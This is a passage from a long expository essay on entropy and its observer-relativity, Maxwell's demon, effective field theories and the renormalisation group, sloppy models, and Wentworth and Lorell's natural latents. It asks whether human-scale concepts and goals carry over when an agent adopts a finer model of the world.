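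After the discovery, an experimenter can make one piston of Whifnium, which lets A2 through but stops A1, and another of Whafnium, which lets A1 through but stops A2. As each gas expands to fill the container, it pushes the piston that stops it and does work. The total work equals the temperature times the new entropy of mixing, or about 1,700 joules at 300 K. An observer who didn't know there were two kinds of argon would see heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work, in apparent violation of the second law.

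Entropy measures the size of the class of microstates in which an experimenter places the system, and that class depends on which macroscopic variables the experimenter has chosen to control. Two experimenters who control different variables can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either making a mistake. Jaynes accordingly restates the second law to say that no one can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the chosen variables.

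Jaynes notes that the discovery of isotopes came close to realizing this example. *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality* (Dieks 2018) reports an apparent consensus that the thermodynamic version of the paradox is not mysterious, because in practice two gases either can be separated or cannot. In a related experiment, Mehl, Lander and colleagues (2012, *Role of Hidden Slow Degrees of Freedom in the Fluctuation Theorem*) magnetically coupled two driven colloidal particles and calculated an "apparent" entropy production from the motion of just one. They point out that applying the fluctuation theorem to observed trajectories assumes that all the slow variables are accessible.

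Jaynes's example partly supports premise 1. After the discovery of Whifnium, someone who ignores it can still use the old entropy to predict correctly every experiment that does not use the new pistons. But the range in which the old description is valid also depends on what people are able to do. Nobody could have stated that condition before the discovery, because it involves an element that was then unknown.

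### Which groupings the dynamics allow

In February 2026 a critic of Wentworth's argument wrote that if describing even a gas requires choices that physics does not dictate, observers with different interests could arrive at different "natural" variables. One such choice is the size of the cells used to count microstates. Classical physics sets no smallest cell, so the number of microstates, and therefore the entropy, has no unique value.

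The choice of cell width does not affect temperature or pressure. If physicists halve the width of every cell in all three spatial directions, each molecule has eight times as many cells to occupy, so W rises by a factor of 8^N and S rises by Nk ln 8. The extra term does not depend on E or V, so it vanishes from ∂S/∂E and ∂S/∂V. *Coarse-graining and symplectic non-squeezing* (2021) describes the general pattern as troubling, because physicists have considerable freedom in how they coarse-grain, yet the quantities they calculate are measurable and independent of the choice. The choice of variables matters more, because in the argon case it determined how much work an experimenter expected to get.

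The critic also objected that the gas argument relies on an assumption about the early universe. Statistical reasoning correctly predicts that a half-melted ice cube will be more melted in ten minutes. Applied to the past, the same reasoning wrongly implies that it was also more melted ten minutes ago. Many physicists and philosophers block that inference by adding the Past Hypothesis, the claim that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. This hypothesis adds to the microscopic laws, but it matters less for forecasting. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* observes that physicists who derive equations for heat flow or diffusion typically make no use of the entropy of the early universe. They assume only that the process they study had an ordinary beginning.

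The main reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that dynamics limits the choice of variables. Robertson argues that a coarse-graining is justified if its variables evolve autonomously, in other words if the grouping closes. Her contrasting example describes everyone in Cambridge by the position of their common centre of mass, which is useless if the only way to predict how the centre of mass will move is to track every person. She rejects the justification given in many textbooks, that measurements have limited precision, which makes the result seem to depend on human observers. She objects that some quantities people can observe do not obey any law of their own, and that physicists derive the standard equations without using the resolution of any instrument.

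*Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) adds that working physicists already use Robertson's test. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) objects that neither the limits of observation nor a gap between micro and macro scales explains why physicists should coarse-grain position and momentum rather than energy. Robertson's test partly answers this objection, because autonomy gives physicists a reason to prefer some groupings, though more than one may qualify.

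Closure can also depend on what happens to the system next, as Erwin Hahn's 1950 spin-echo experiment shows. Many atomic nuclei behave like tiny magnets that rotate in a magnetic field. The nuclei in Hahn's sample started out aligned and gave a strong combined signal, but they rotated at slightly different rates, so they drifted out of step and the signal faded. A radio pulse then put the faster ones as far behind as they had been ahead. They caught up, and the signal returned as an echo. Just before the pulse, the sample looked the same on a large scale as one whose nuclei had never been aligned, but the same pulse would not have produced an echo in that other sample.

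Some philosophers and physicists concluded from Hahn's spin-echo experiment that coarse-graining should be rejected altogether. Robertson replies that nobody should expect the method to work in this case, because the discarded details clearly affect the later signal. Her only explanation for why such cases should be rare is that "nature is kind". For a gas, a better explanation is that molecular collisions amplify small errors. If an experimenter reversed every molecule's velocity with an error of 10⁻³⁰ radians, the molecules would retrace about 13 collisions before the error grew too large for them to continue. Hahn's nuclei did not amplify small errors in this way, so one pulse was enough to restore their order.

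The philosopher of physics Wayne Myrvold holds that heat, work and entropy are relative to the means an agent has for manipulating a system. David Wallace, also a philosopher of physics, treats thermodynamics as a control theory, which describes the changes an agent can bring about using operations from a fixed list. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl 2023) defends views of this kind against the charge that they make thermodynamics subjective. Whether a laboratory has a Whifnium piston is a physical fact that doesn't depend on what anyone there believes. The paper compares this relativity to available means with special relativity, in which some quantities depend on a frame of reference but not on anyone's mind.

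### Maxwell's demon

James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber heats up and the other cools without any work being done on the gas. As Robertson and Prunkl explain, Maxwell thought that no law of physics ruled this out. He described heat as energy "we cannot lay hold of and direct at pleasure", and people might one day learn to do so.

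Szilard reduced the idea to a box with one molecule in it, kept at a temperature T by its surroundings. The demon slides a partition into the middle and checks which half the molecule is in. It then lets the partition act as a piston, which the molecule pushes into the empty half. As the volume doubles, the molecule does work

∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

and it draws the same amount of heat from the surroundings. At 300 K this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The demon would need 10²² cycles to lift a one-kilogram weight about three metres, but it could repeat the cycle for as long as it liked, turning heat into work each time.

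The usual answer is to include the demon's memory in the entropy calculation. Each cycle leaves it with one bit, "left" or "right", and a finite memory eventually fills up and must be reset. According to Landauer's principle, resetting one bit raises the entropy elsewhere by at least k ln 2. At temperature T this requires at least kT ln 2 of work, which cancels the gain. Robertson and Prunkl report that many physicists treat the principle as settled, while philosophers such as John Norton have justly criticised some of its proofs for relying on particular mechanisms. Robertson and Prunkl still see good reasons to rule out a demon that would let engines beat the known limit on efficiency. That limit still holds even though experimenters can now manipulate single molecules.

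The second law holds for the box, the demon and the surroundings together once the demon's memory is counted, but energy, volume and particle number are still not a sufficient description of the gas. These values are the same whether or not the demon knows which half the molecule is in, yet only a demon that knows can reliably extract the work. Wentworth's argument does not cover this case, because the demon measures again on every cycle and acts on what it finds. Physicists defined heat, work and entropy under conditions that exclude this kind of control, and predicting what an agent with such control can do with a gas requires knowing what is in its memory.

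## Effective theories and their range of validity

An effective theory is accurate for a stated range of scales and does not need the details of finer ones. Thermodynamics is one. Newton's laws are another, as *The Theory of Parity Violation in Few-Nucleon Systems* (2013) points out, because they approximate relativity and quantum mechanics for large, slow objects. In the argon example, nobody could have stated the limits of the old description before the discovery of Whifnium. By contrast, particle physicists have many effective theories for which they can estimate how wrong a prediction will be, and roughly where the theory will stop working, before anyone knows what will replace it.

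### How to build an effective theory

Engineers can design a bridge using the measured stiffness and density of steel without knowing the mass of the Higgs boson. Manohar (2018) starts from this example in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* and develops it into a procedure. A physicist chooses a scale, keeps only the variables that matter at that scale, and writes down the interactions between them that the known symmetries allow. Each interaction has a constant that summarizes the effects of finer detail. The physicist measures the few constants that matter most and neglects the others, whose effects are smaller by known powers of a ratio of scales.

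Electrostatics provides a simple case. Suppose some electric charges lie within a region of size a, and someone measures the voltage they produce at a much greater distance r. Along any one direction, and in suitable units, the voltage has the form

V = (1/r) [c₀ + c₁(a/r) + c₂(a/r)² + …],

where the constants c₀, c₁, c₂ depend on how the charges are arranged and are usually of order 1. If the region is a centimetre across and the observer is a metre away, a/r is 0.01. Keeping only c₀ gives an error of about 1%, and adding c₁ reduces it to about 0.01%. The observer can measure these constants without ever seeing a charge, and can work out the approximate size of the region from how quickly the terms shrink.

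In general, if δ is the small ratio and the calculation keeps terms up to δⁿ, the error is about δⁿ⁺¹. Manohar contrasts this with models that have no such series, such as one that treats protons and similar particles as groups of slow-moving quarks. That model gets their properties right to about 25%, but it has no next term that would reduce the error. In an effective theory, keeping more terms can make the error as small as needed, but it also means measuring more constants. For the charges, allowing for all directions, the first term needs one constant, the first two need four and the first three need nine.

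A distant observer can miss a finer scale. If the charges sit in tight clumps, the observer could discover the size of the clumps only by spotting patterns in very precise values of the constants, which is much easier for someone who already knows the clumps exist.

The size of the error also depends on the question. The weak interaction, the force behind beta decay, shifts the energy levels of a hydrogen atom by about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts, less than one part in a hundred trillion of the energy that binds the atom. Almost any calculation about hydrogen can leave out this shift. But the weak interaction, unlike electromagnetism and the strong force, distinguishes left from right, so a calculation of left-right asymmetry in atoms would miss most of the effect without it.

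### Fermi's theory of beta decay

In beta decay a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. In 1933 Enrico Fermi modeled this as four particles interacting at a single point, with one constant, G_F, setting the strength of the interaction. According to *Bottoms Up* (2022), the theory could accommodate the later discovery that weak interactions distinguish left from right, and it became the standard description of weak processes at low energy.

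In the Standard Model, the current theory of particle physics, the neutron becomes a proton by emitting a W boson, which then turns into the electron and the antineutrino. The W has a mass of about 80.4 GeV, where one GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton. It travels only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, a few hundred times less than the radius of a proton, so at low energies the four particles appear to meet at a point.

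If the W carries energy E and has mass M, it contributes a factor

1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²) [1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …].

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term, and G_F absorbs the 1/M². The table gives the error in this factor, ignoring the W's instability.

| Energy | First term only | First two terms | First three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GeV | 1.5 in a million | 2 in a trillion | less than 1 in 10¹⁷ |
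| 10 GeV | 1.5% | 0.024% | 0.0004% |
| 40 GeV | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 100 GeV | 155% | 239% | 370% |

In the decay of a free neutron, the energy E is about 0.001 GeV, and the error in Fermi's theory is about 1.5 parts in ten billion. Each extra term in the expansion improves the prediction at 40 GeV and makes it worse at 100 GeV. The expansion fails near 80 GeV, where there is enough energy to produce a real W, a particle for which Fermi's theory has no variable.

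Physicists before the Standard Model could not have drawn up this table because they did not know M, but they did know G_F. The muon, a heavier version of the electron, decays after 2.2 microseconds on average, which fixes G_F at about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². This makes 1/√G_F about 300 GeV, the natural first guess for the energy at which the theory will fail.

That guess is nearly four times too high. G_F depends on both the mass of the W and how strongly the W interacts with other particles, and because that interaction is fairly weak, a lighter W gives the same G_F. The guess correctly implies that the theory has a limit and that errors grow as E², but it puts the error at 40 GeV at about 2%, when the true figure is 25%.

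A better estimate requires measuring the corrections themselves. Manohar describes how experimenters found the mass of the Z boson, the electrically neutral partner of the W, by measuring how a left–right asymmetry in electron scattering changes with energy. The mass gave them the scale at which a fuller theory was needed. Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, notes that long before physicists replaced Fermi's theory, they expected it to start failing at around 100 GeV.

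All such estimates assume the right variables and symmetries. Two photons of visible light, for example, hardly ever scatter off each other. Manohar estimates the rate using a theory that contains only photons, and gets within about 50% of the exact result. Ignoring gauge invariance, the symmetry that restricts how photons can interact, would make the estimate too high by a factor of roughly 10⁴³.

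### The renormalisation group

Fermi's theory leaves out one particle at one known scale. The renormalisation group is a more general method for working out how the description of a system changes as it becomes coarser. One example is a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, in which only neighbours interact. Let K be the interaction strength divided by the temperature. Each neighbouring pair contributes a factor e^K to the probability of an arrangement if the two magnets are aligned, and e^(−K) if they are opposed.

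Now remove every second magnet from the description, while keeping the probabilities for the others exactly right. Consider one removed magnet and its two neighbours. If the neighbours are aligned, adding up the two possibilities for the magnet between them gives e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they are opposed, the sum is 2. The remaining magnets therefore behave like a row with a new strength K′, where

e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2.

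The new row has the same form as the old one, so the step can be repeated. Starting from K = 1, the strength falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. A row that starts at K = 2 needs about three more steps to reach 0.01. After enough steps, both rows look like magnets that do not interact.

A common way to coarsen a grid of magnets is to replace each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the block does. In two or three dimensions, each coarsening step also produces interactions between more distant magnets and among groups of them. Physicists then have to track many interaction strengths, which they picture together as a point moving through a space of possible theories. They call strengths that grow from step to step relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. Fermi's interaction is irrelevant in this sense because its effective strength, G_F E², shrinks as the energy E decreases,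 from about one in a thousand at 10 GeV to about one in a hundred billion at 0.001 GeV. Weak interactions are weak in everyday matter because everyday energies are far below the mass of the W.

Theories that differ only in irrelevant strengths give the same large-scale predictions, a property physicists call universality. The most striking cases occur at critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to the distance from that temperature raised to the power of about 0.33. Magnetism vanishes with the same power in materials whose atoms can point only up or down, although the two systems have almost nothing in common at the scale of atoms. This kind of universality holds only near the critical point, as Rizi explains, and even there changing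 a relevant strength changes the behaviour. Freeborn adds that the name is misleading, because not every fine-grained theory leads to the same coarse one.

### Decoupling

In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a theorem that explains much of the success of effective theories. At energies far below a heavy particle's mass, each of the particle's effects either shifts the constants of the low-energy theory or shrinks as a power of energy divided by mass. For example, charged particles make the strength of the electric force vary slightly with energy. At an energy of a tenth of its mass, a heavy charged particle contributes only about 0.2% as much to this variation as at very high energies.

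The decoupling theorem assumes that a particle's interactions do not grow stronger with its mass. The top quark violates this assumption, so some of its effects at lower energies grow with its mass. Physicists used these effects to estimate the mass before they had produced a top quark.

Decoupling makes low-energy predictions insensitive to finer detail as long as the constants in them come from low-energy measurements. The constants themselves can depend on that detail. Manohar considers fixing the strength of the strong force at very high energy and then varying the mass of the top quark. The proton's mass would vary as the top's mass to the power 2/27, so doubling the top's mass would raise the proton's by about 5% and make steel denser. Bridge builders can ignore the top quark only because they measure the density of steel directly.

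In 1966 physicists calculated how pions, the particles that help to bind atomic nuclei, scatter off each other, although nobody had yet written down the underlying theory of quarks and gluons. The pion theory has no variables for quarks. Even now, physicists cannot derive its constants from the quark theory with pen and paper and usually fit them to experiments. A human-scale concept might likewise keep working without any known rule that connects it to a finer description. People could still apply the concept directly, but an agent with a molecular model would lack the rule it needs to connect its model to the concept.

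Some philosophers have concluded that effective theories count against reduction, the idea that a finer theory entails the coarser one. Jonathan Bain argues that the steps from the finer theory to the coarser one involve approximation and guesswork, so they are not a deduction. *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization* (2014) replies that many of these steps are derivations by the ordinary informal standards of mathematics and physics. The reply seems right about cases like Fermi's theory, where the derivation takes a few lines. The derived theory can still use different variables. Manohar warns that the electron field in Fermi's theory is not the electron field of the Standard Model, though physicists write both with the same symbol. The two fields agree to a first approximation, but their relation beyond that has to be calculated.

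Predictive success also does not always single out one set of entities. In a world with one dimension of space, the sine-Gordon model and the Thirring model make identical predictions but treat different particles as basic. The Thirring model's basic particle is a stable wave in the sine-Gordon model, whose own basic particle is a bound pair in the Thirring model. An agent could predict equally well with either model, but a goal about elementary particles would refer to different things in each.

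### Sloppy models

Simplified models often work even though most sciences have no heavy particles to leave out. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) offers an explanation that covers both physics and other fields. It examines how much a model's predictions change when its constants change, whereas closure concerns how states are grouped. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the first parameter-space compression and the second state-space compression. It connects parameter-space compression to the tendency of neural networks with different designs to arrive at similar internal representations.

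Machta and colleagues' simpler example is a particle that hops along a line. At each step it stays where it is or moves up to three places in either direction, so there are seven probabilities. They set all seven to 1/7 and use the Fisher information to measure how easily an observer could detect a small change in them. If the observer looks after a single step, changes in all seven are equally easy to detect. After many steps, only changes in a few combinations of the probabilities are easy to detect. The easiest to detect is a change in the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by the average drift and then the diffusion constant, which controls how fast the particles spread. Finer features of the hopping rule become harder to detect as the number of steps grows.

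A comparison with a second rule shows how much disappears. Under the second rule, the particle stays put or moves one or three places in either direction, and each of these five outcomes has probability 1/5. It never moves two places, so a single move of that length is enough to tell the rules apart. But both rules have zero average drift and the same spread per step. After 100 steps, they scatter particles in nearly the same bell-shaped pattern, with a standard deviation of 20 places, and an observer would have to look at millions of particles to tell which rule produced it.

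Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in a 64 by 64 grid of magnets with thirteen constants, one for an outside magnetic field and the rest for interactions between nearby magnets. They kept the grid at its critical temperature and calculated what an observer could learn about the constants from fewer and fewer of the magnets. Two combinations of constants remained easy to detect, one measuring the distance from the critical temperature and the other the outside field, while the other combinations became harder to detect.

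Models in biology show a similar hierarchy. Researchers call them sloppy because most combinations of their constants hardly affect the predictions, while a few "stiff" combinations affect them strongly. Measuring the least important combination may require ten billion times as much data as measuring the most important. Freeborn discusses a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, with 15 equations and 48 constants. Mark Transtrum and Peng Qiu reduced it to 6 equations and 12 constants, and it still worked for its intended purpose. A single constant replaced the eight that had described a chain of four reactions.

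This gives the argument about values some of the support it needs outside physics. People predict one another fairly well while knowing almost nothing about neurons, and sloppiness could explain how. But Machta and colleagues point out that a biological model is sloppy only for experiments on its collective behaviour, and that experiments designed to measure one constant at a time would show no hierarchy. Many of these systems also lack a clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, so the systematic methods of physics cannot simplify them. Freeborn objects that sloppiness explains successful science only for systems that are sloppy, and leaves open why so many are. Mathematicians have shown that models whose predictions vary smoothly enough tend to be sloppy, but that leaves the question of why so much of nature is smooth enough.

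### When the expansion fails

An expansion in a small ratio can fail however small the ratio is. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines, approximates the wave theory for short wavelengths. At the edge of a rainbow, however, the rays bunch together and ray optics predicts infinite brightness. In the wave theory the brightness there is finite but grows as the wavelength λ shrinks, in proportion to λ^(−1/3). Light with a thousandth of the wavelength would be ten times as bright. No series that starts with the ray prediction and adds small corrections can reproduce this. Physicists call the limit λ → 0 singular.

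The philosopher Robert Batterman argued in *The Devil in the Details* (2002) that explaining the pattern of light in a rainbow requires both wave and ray optics, since the wave calculation is organised around the rays that ray optics describes. The philosopher Gordon Belot replied that someone who knew only the wave theory could find the same structures in its mathematics. If Batterman is right, some coarse concepts are indispensable even to people who have the finer theory. That would support the persistence of such concepts, although the example is one in which the coarse theory's own predictions are badly wrong.

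Turbulence poses a different difficulty because it has no gap between scales. In a storm, eddies range from kilometres to about a millimetre across, and energy passes continually from larger eddies to smaller ones. If an engineer writes the air's velocity as an average plus a fluctuation and then averages the equations of motion, the result contains a new unknown, the average product of two fluctuations. The equation for that unknown contains products of three fluctuations, the next contains products of four, and so on, so the averages alone are never enough to predict later averages.

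In practice, engineers end the chain with a rule that estimates the missing term from the averages. Modellers call such a rule a closure because it stands in for the property that the coarse variables lack. Usually no small ratio guarantees its accuracy, so engineers have to test where they can trust it.

Machine learning can now supply such rules. NeuralGCM, a model of the atmosphere that Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air flow on a coarse grid and uses a neural network for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. The network was trained on records of past weather. NeuralGCM's forecasts rival those of leading weather models, and it can simulate decades of climate, but its developers report that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. They found this limit by testing the model, whereas physicists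 could predict the failure of Fermi's theory from a constant in its equations.

The mass of the Higgs boson, about 125 GeV, raises a further doubt about whether fine and coarse scales always separate. If the Standard Model is an effective theory that a finer theory replaces at a much higher energy Λ, then by a common estimate the finer theory contributes terms of order Λ² to the square of the Higgs mass. If Λ is 10¹⁶ GeV, these terms would have to cancel to about one part in 10²⁸ to leave the measured mass. Physicists call this the hierarchy problem, and many have taken it as a sign that new particles must exist at energies well below Λ.

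Manohar thinks the problem rests on a mistake. The extreme sensitivity appears only when someone calculates a low-energy quantity from high-energy constants. With the measured Higgs mass as an input, the effective theory works normally, and more than 40 years of searches have not found the new particles that physicists expected because of the argument. Other physicists still want to know why the two scales are so far apart. Manohar's reply creates a difficulty for the argument about values, because the agent in the molecular model has to calculate coarse quantities from fine detail. If a coarse quantity depends on near-perfect cancellations, a small error in the fine model will ruin the calculation, even though the quantity exists and people can measure it easily.

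### A crack in silicon

Sometimes the coarse theory fails in one small part of a system and works everywhere else. The equations of elasticity treat a material as continuous, and in a cracked piece of silicon they work very well far from the crack. At the tip, chemical bonds stretch and break, and only quantum mechanics describes that properly. A quantum calculation for the whole piece would take far too much computation. But we cannot study the tip in isolation, because the pull on its bonds comes from the strain in the rest of the silicon.

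In 1998 Farid Abraham and colleagues simulated such a crack with three theories at once. They used an approximate form of quantum mechanics at the tip, molecular dynamics (in which atoms move under simple classical forces) around it, and continuum mechanics farther out. Joining the regions was the hard part. At the outer boundary, they made the continuum grid finer until its points matched the positions of atoms, and blended the energies from the two theories. At the inner boundary, the quantum calculation would have treated the outermost atoms as having broken bonds, so the team attached invented atoms called "silogens", which each form a single bond as hydrogen does but have properties adjusted to imitate silicon.

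The philosopher Eric Winsberg points out that the three theories are inconsistent. Matter is continuous in one and made of atoms in the other two, and the atoms obey classical laws in one region and quantum laws in the next. The simulation is not based on a single account of what silicon is, and the silogens it uses do not exist. Winsberg concludes that useful models can combine contradictory theories, and that deliberate fictions can make them more reliable.

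Batterman, by contrast, argues in his essay *The Tyranny of Scales* that the bulk behaviour of materials such as steel depends on grains, voids and other structures of intermediate size, which researchers would miss if they looked only at atoms or only at the continuum. *Emergence* similarly recommends looking for an intermediate scale at which new entities form and interact only weakly.

Both readings count against the view that a finer model simply replaces a coarser one. Winsberg's reading is more encouraging for the argument about values, because it suggests that an agent could use human-scale concepts alongside a fine model without first making the two consistent. However, Abraham and colleagues knew where elasticity would fail and could draw the boundary around that region. Nobody has a comparable way to tell where people can no longer rely on a concept such as harm to make the right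 judgments.

### What survives a change of theory

Some philosophers think effective theories can also be used to decide which parts of current physics to believe. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true. Their critics point out that many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, and ask how anyone could know in advance which parts of today's theories will last. Fraser (2018) suggests that this question may be answerable if asked about one theory at a time. James Fraser and Porter Williams both propose believing in the features of a theory that the renormalisation group shows to be insensitive to unknown physics at shorter distances. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023), which mainly follows Williams, places this "effective realism" between the view that everything in our best theories is literally true and the view that science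 aims only at correct predictions.

One of Fraser's candidates is the correlation function, which measures how the values of a field at different places vary together. It stays the same under the renormalisation group, and physicists use it to calculate what experimenters will observe. Critics reply that it is unclear what it would mean to believe in correlation functions.

A more serious objection concerns the range of theories across which the features are stable. Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argues that the method only moves the sceptic's doubts back a level. The calculations show that a result is stable across a certain collection of theories, but the true theory may not belong to that collection. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) reports her suggestion that the possible high-energy theories may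 extend beyond quantum field theory. Sébastien Rivat agrees that effective theories contain their own limits of validity, but argues that taking those limits seriously creates problems for some of the beliefs that Williams and Fraser want to keep.

Ruetsche's historical example, which Freeborn retells, is gravity. In the late nineteenth century, Newton's law conflicted with astronomical data. Physicists could have added small corrections to the law and produced an effective theory that fitted the data and reduced to Newton's law under the right conditions. General relativity, which replaced Newton's law, has different assumptions and symmetries, and adding such corrections would not have led to it.

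Defenders can appeal to an argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg. He thought it very likely that any quantum theory will look like a quantum field theory at low enough energies, if it respects special relativity at those energies and distant experiments do not affect each other. This would cover many theories that nobody has thought of. But Weinberg had no proof, and the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that the true theory meets his conditions.

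Premise 1 does not depend on which side of this debate is right. General relativity overturned Newton's account of what gravity is, yet engineers still use Newton's law for bridges and most spacecraft because its predictions remain accurate when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Ruetsche's objection is a stronger challenge to the idea that a theory's limits can always be found from the theory itself. Newton's law does not indicate where it will fail, because the limit involves the speed of light, which does not appear in the law.

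Accurate predictions are also not enough for the argument about values, because people's goals refer to things as well as to numbers. Freeborn observes that even a stiff combination of constants has a meaning only within a model. In the reduced model of the cell, the constant that replaced eight others appears to be the rate of a single reaction between two proteins. In the full model that reaction doesn't exist, and the constant summarises a chain of several reactions. Someone who wanted to speed up "the reaction" could still use the constant to predict the outcome, but would have to decide which steps in the chain they had meant.

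## Natural latents and translation between models

Physicists expect a new theory to reproduce the successes of the theory it replaces. They would have rejected general relativity, for example, if it had not matched Newton's law wherever that law was known to work. In 1971 the philosopher of science Heinz Post called this requirement the general correspondence principle. Users of LessWrong, a forum about AI alignment and rationality, call a looser version Egan's law, after the novelist Greg Egan's line "It all adds up to normality."

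The principle preserves a theory's predictions but not the concepts used to make them. In Newton's theory, a force pulls the Moon toward the Earth. In general relativity, gravity is not a force, and the Moon follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. An agent whose goal is to minimise the gravitational force on a spacecraft could switch theories, keep nearly all its predictions, and no longer know what its goal referred to. John Wentworth wanted a theorem that would guarantee that concepts carry over too.

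### The Telephone Theorem

An early step was Wentworth's 2021 Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous player's version, so no version can contain more information about the original message than the one before it. Since the amount of information can never rise or drop below zero, it must eventually level off. According to the theorem, any information that survives a very long line is carried by quantities that each step passes on with essentially perfect accuracy.

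Suppose the message is a single yes or no and each player mishears it 10% of the time. The second player has 0.53 bits of information about the original, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. After ten steps 0.008 bits remain, and after twenty about 0.0001. If every player also whispers in the language they heard, the last player will know which language the first one spoke and almost nothing else. In Wentworth's gas argument, energy corresponds to the language.

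The theorem shows which information can travel far, but it does not compare two agents' models of the same thing.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) compares two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observables with latent variables, which neither observes directly, and the two may use completely different ones. The paper examines when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is. Such a function is a translation map from Bob's ontology to hers.

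Suppose someone tosses a coin. Two people then each draw a card from their own pack, which is red-backed if the coin landed heads and blue-backed if it landed tails. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two cards, front and back, and let Alice's latent L be the colour of the backs. L has two properties.

- **Mediation.** Once you know the colour, neither card gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L).
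- **Redundancy.** You can read the colour off either card alone: L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A natural latent is a latent that both mediates and is redundant. Each property is easy to achieve without the other. The whole of the first card, taken as a latent, mediates, because once you know it, you can learn nothing more about it from the second card. But it is not redundant, because you can't determine it from the second card. A constant is redundant, because you can determine it from anything, but it does not mediate, because it doesn't explain why the backs match.

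The central theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Let M be a latent of Bob's that mediates, and fix its value. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity that is independent of itself can take only one value. Each value of M therefore comes with exactly one value of L, which makes L a function of M. Bob might never think about colours, only about which of two shops supplied the packs, but anything that fully explains why the backs match must determine their colour.

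A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning every other mediator contains it, and also the largest redundant quantity. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in their labels.

The conditions are also necessary. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of any mediator Bob might use. Bob might use X₁ itself or X₂ itself, so her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Mediation has to be assumed because a constant is a function of anything Bob could use, and so meets the guarantee whether or not it mediates.

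If Alice's latent is not natural, she has no guarantee that it can be computed from every possible Bob's latents, but it may still be computable from the actual Bob's.

### Coin flips and temperature

In most real cases the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once M is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about L that remains after seeing just one of the observables. The uncertainty about L that remains once M is known is then

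H(L | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The paper works this out for a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches usually have the same one. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Most of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up roughly 6% of the possibilities.

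The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch fixes its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and tracking the errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, fairly close to this bound.

The median does not determine the bias. The two batches share roughly four bits of information, and the median can account for at most one of them, so it is redundant but not a natural latent. The theorem still guarantees that Bob's latents determine the median, because this half of the result requires only that Alice's concept be redundant and that Bob's latents mediate.

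In a room at equilibrium and at a known pressure, temperature is almost perfectly redundant across two half-litre samples of air from opposite ends, because fluctuations in samples this large are tiny. Collisions have scrambled everything else, so once you know the temperature, the molecules in one sample give you practically no further information about those in the other. Redundancy fails just after someone opens a window, when neither sample is enough to determine the room's average temperature.

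Even at equilibrium, Alice has to round the temperature, because no sample determines it exactly. If she rounds to the nearest millionth of a degree, either sample leaves less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value. But the samples still share about six bits of information about the digits she dropped, so the rounded temperature mediates imperfectly. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy. Coarse rounding is safe for translation, and so is the statement "the room is warmer than 20 °C", unless the temperature is extremely close to 20 °C.

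The observables can also be separated in time. Wentworth and Lorell consider a Markov chain in which one part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest is scrambled. The lasting part is then approximately a natural latent between the states at the start and end of the period. In the earlier fast-mixing example of approximate closure, a system in macrostate A has about a 97% chance of still being there ten steps later, when its state practically no longer depends on whether it started in a₁ or a₂. If B is equally long-lived, whether the system is in A or B is approximately a natural latent over those ten steps.

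A variable can be closed without being a natural latent, however. In the Ehrenfest model, the number of molecules in one chamber exactly follows a law that depends only on that number, but it drifts toward an even split. After a long enough time, you could not infer the starting number from the final state, so the number is not a natural latent between the initial and final states.

### When there is no natural latent

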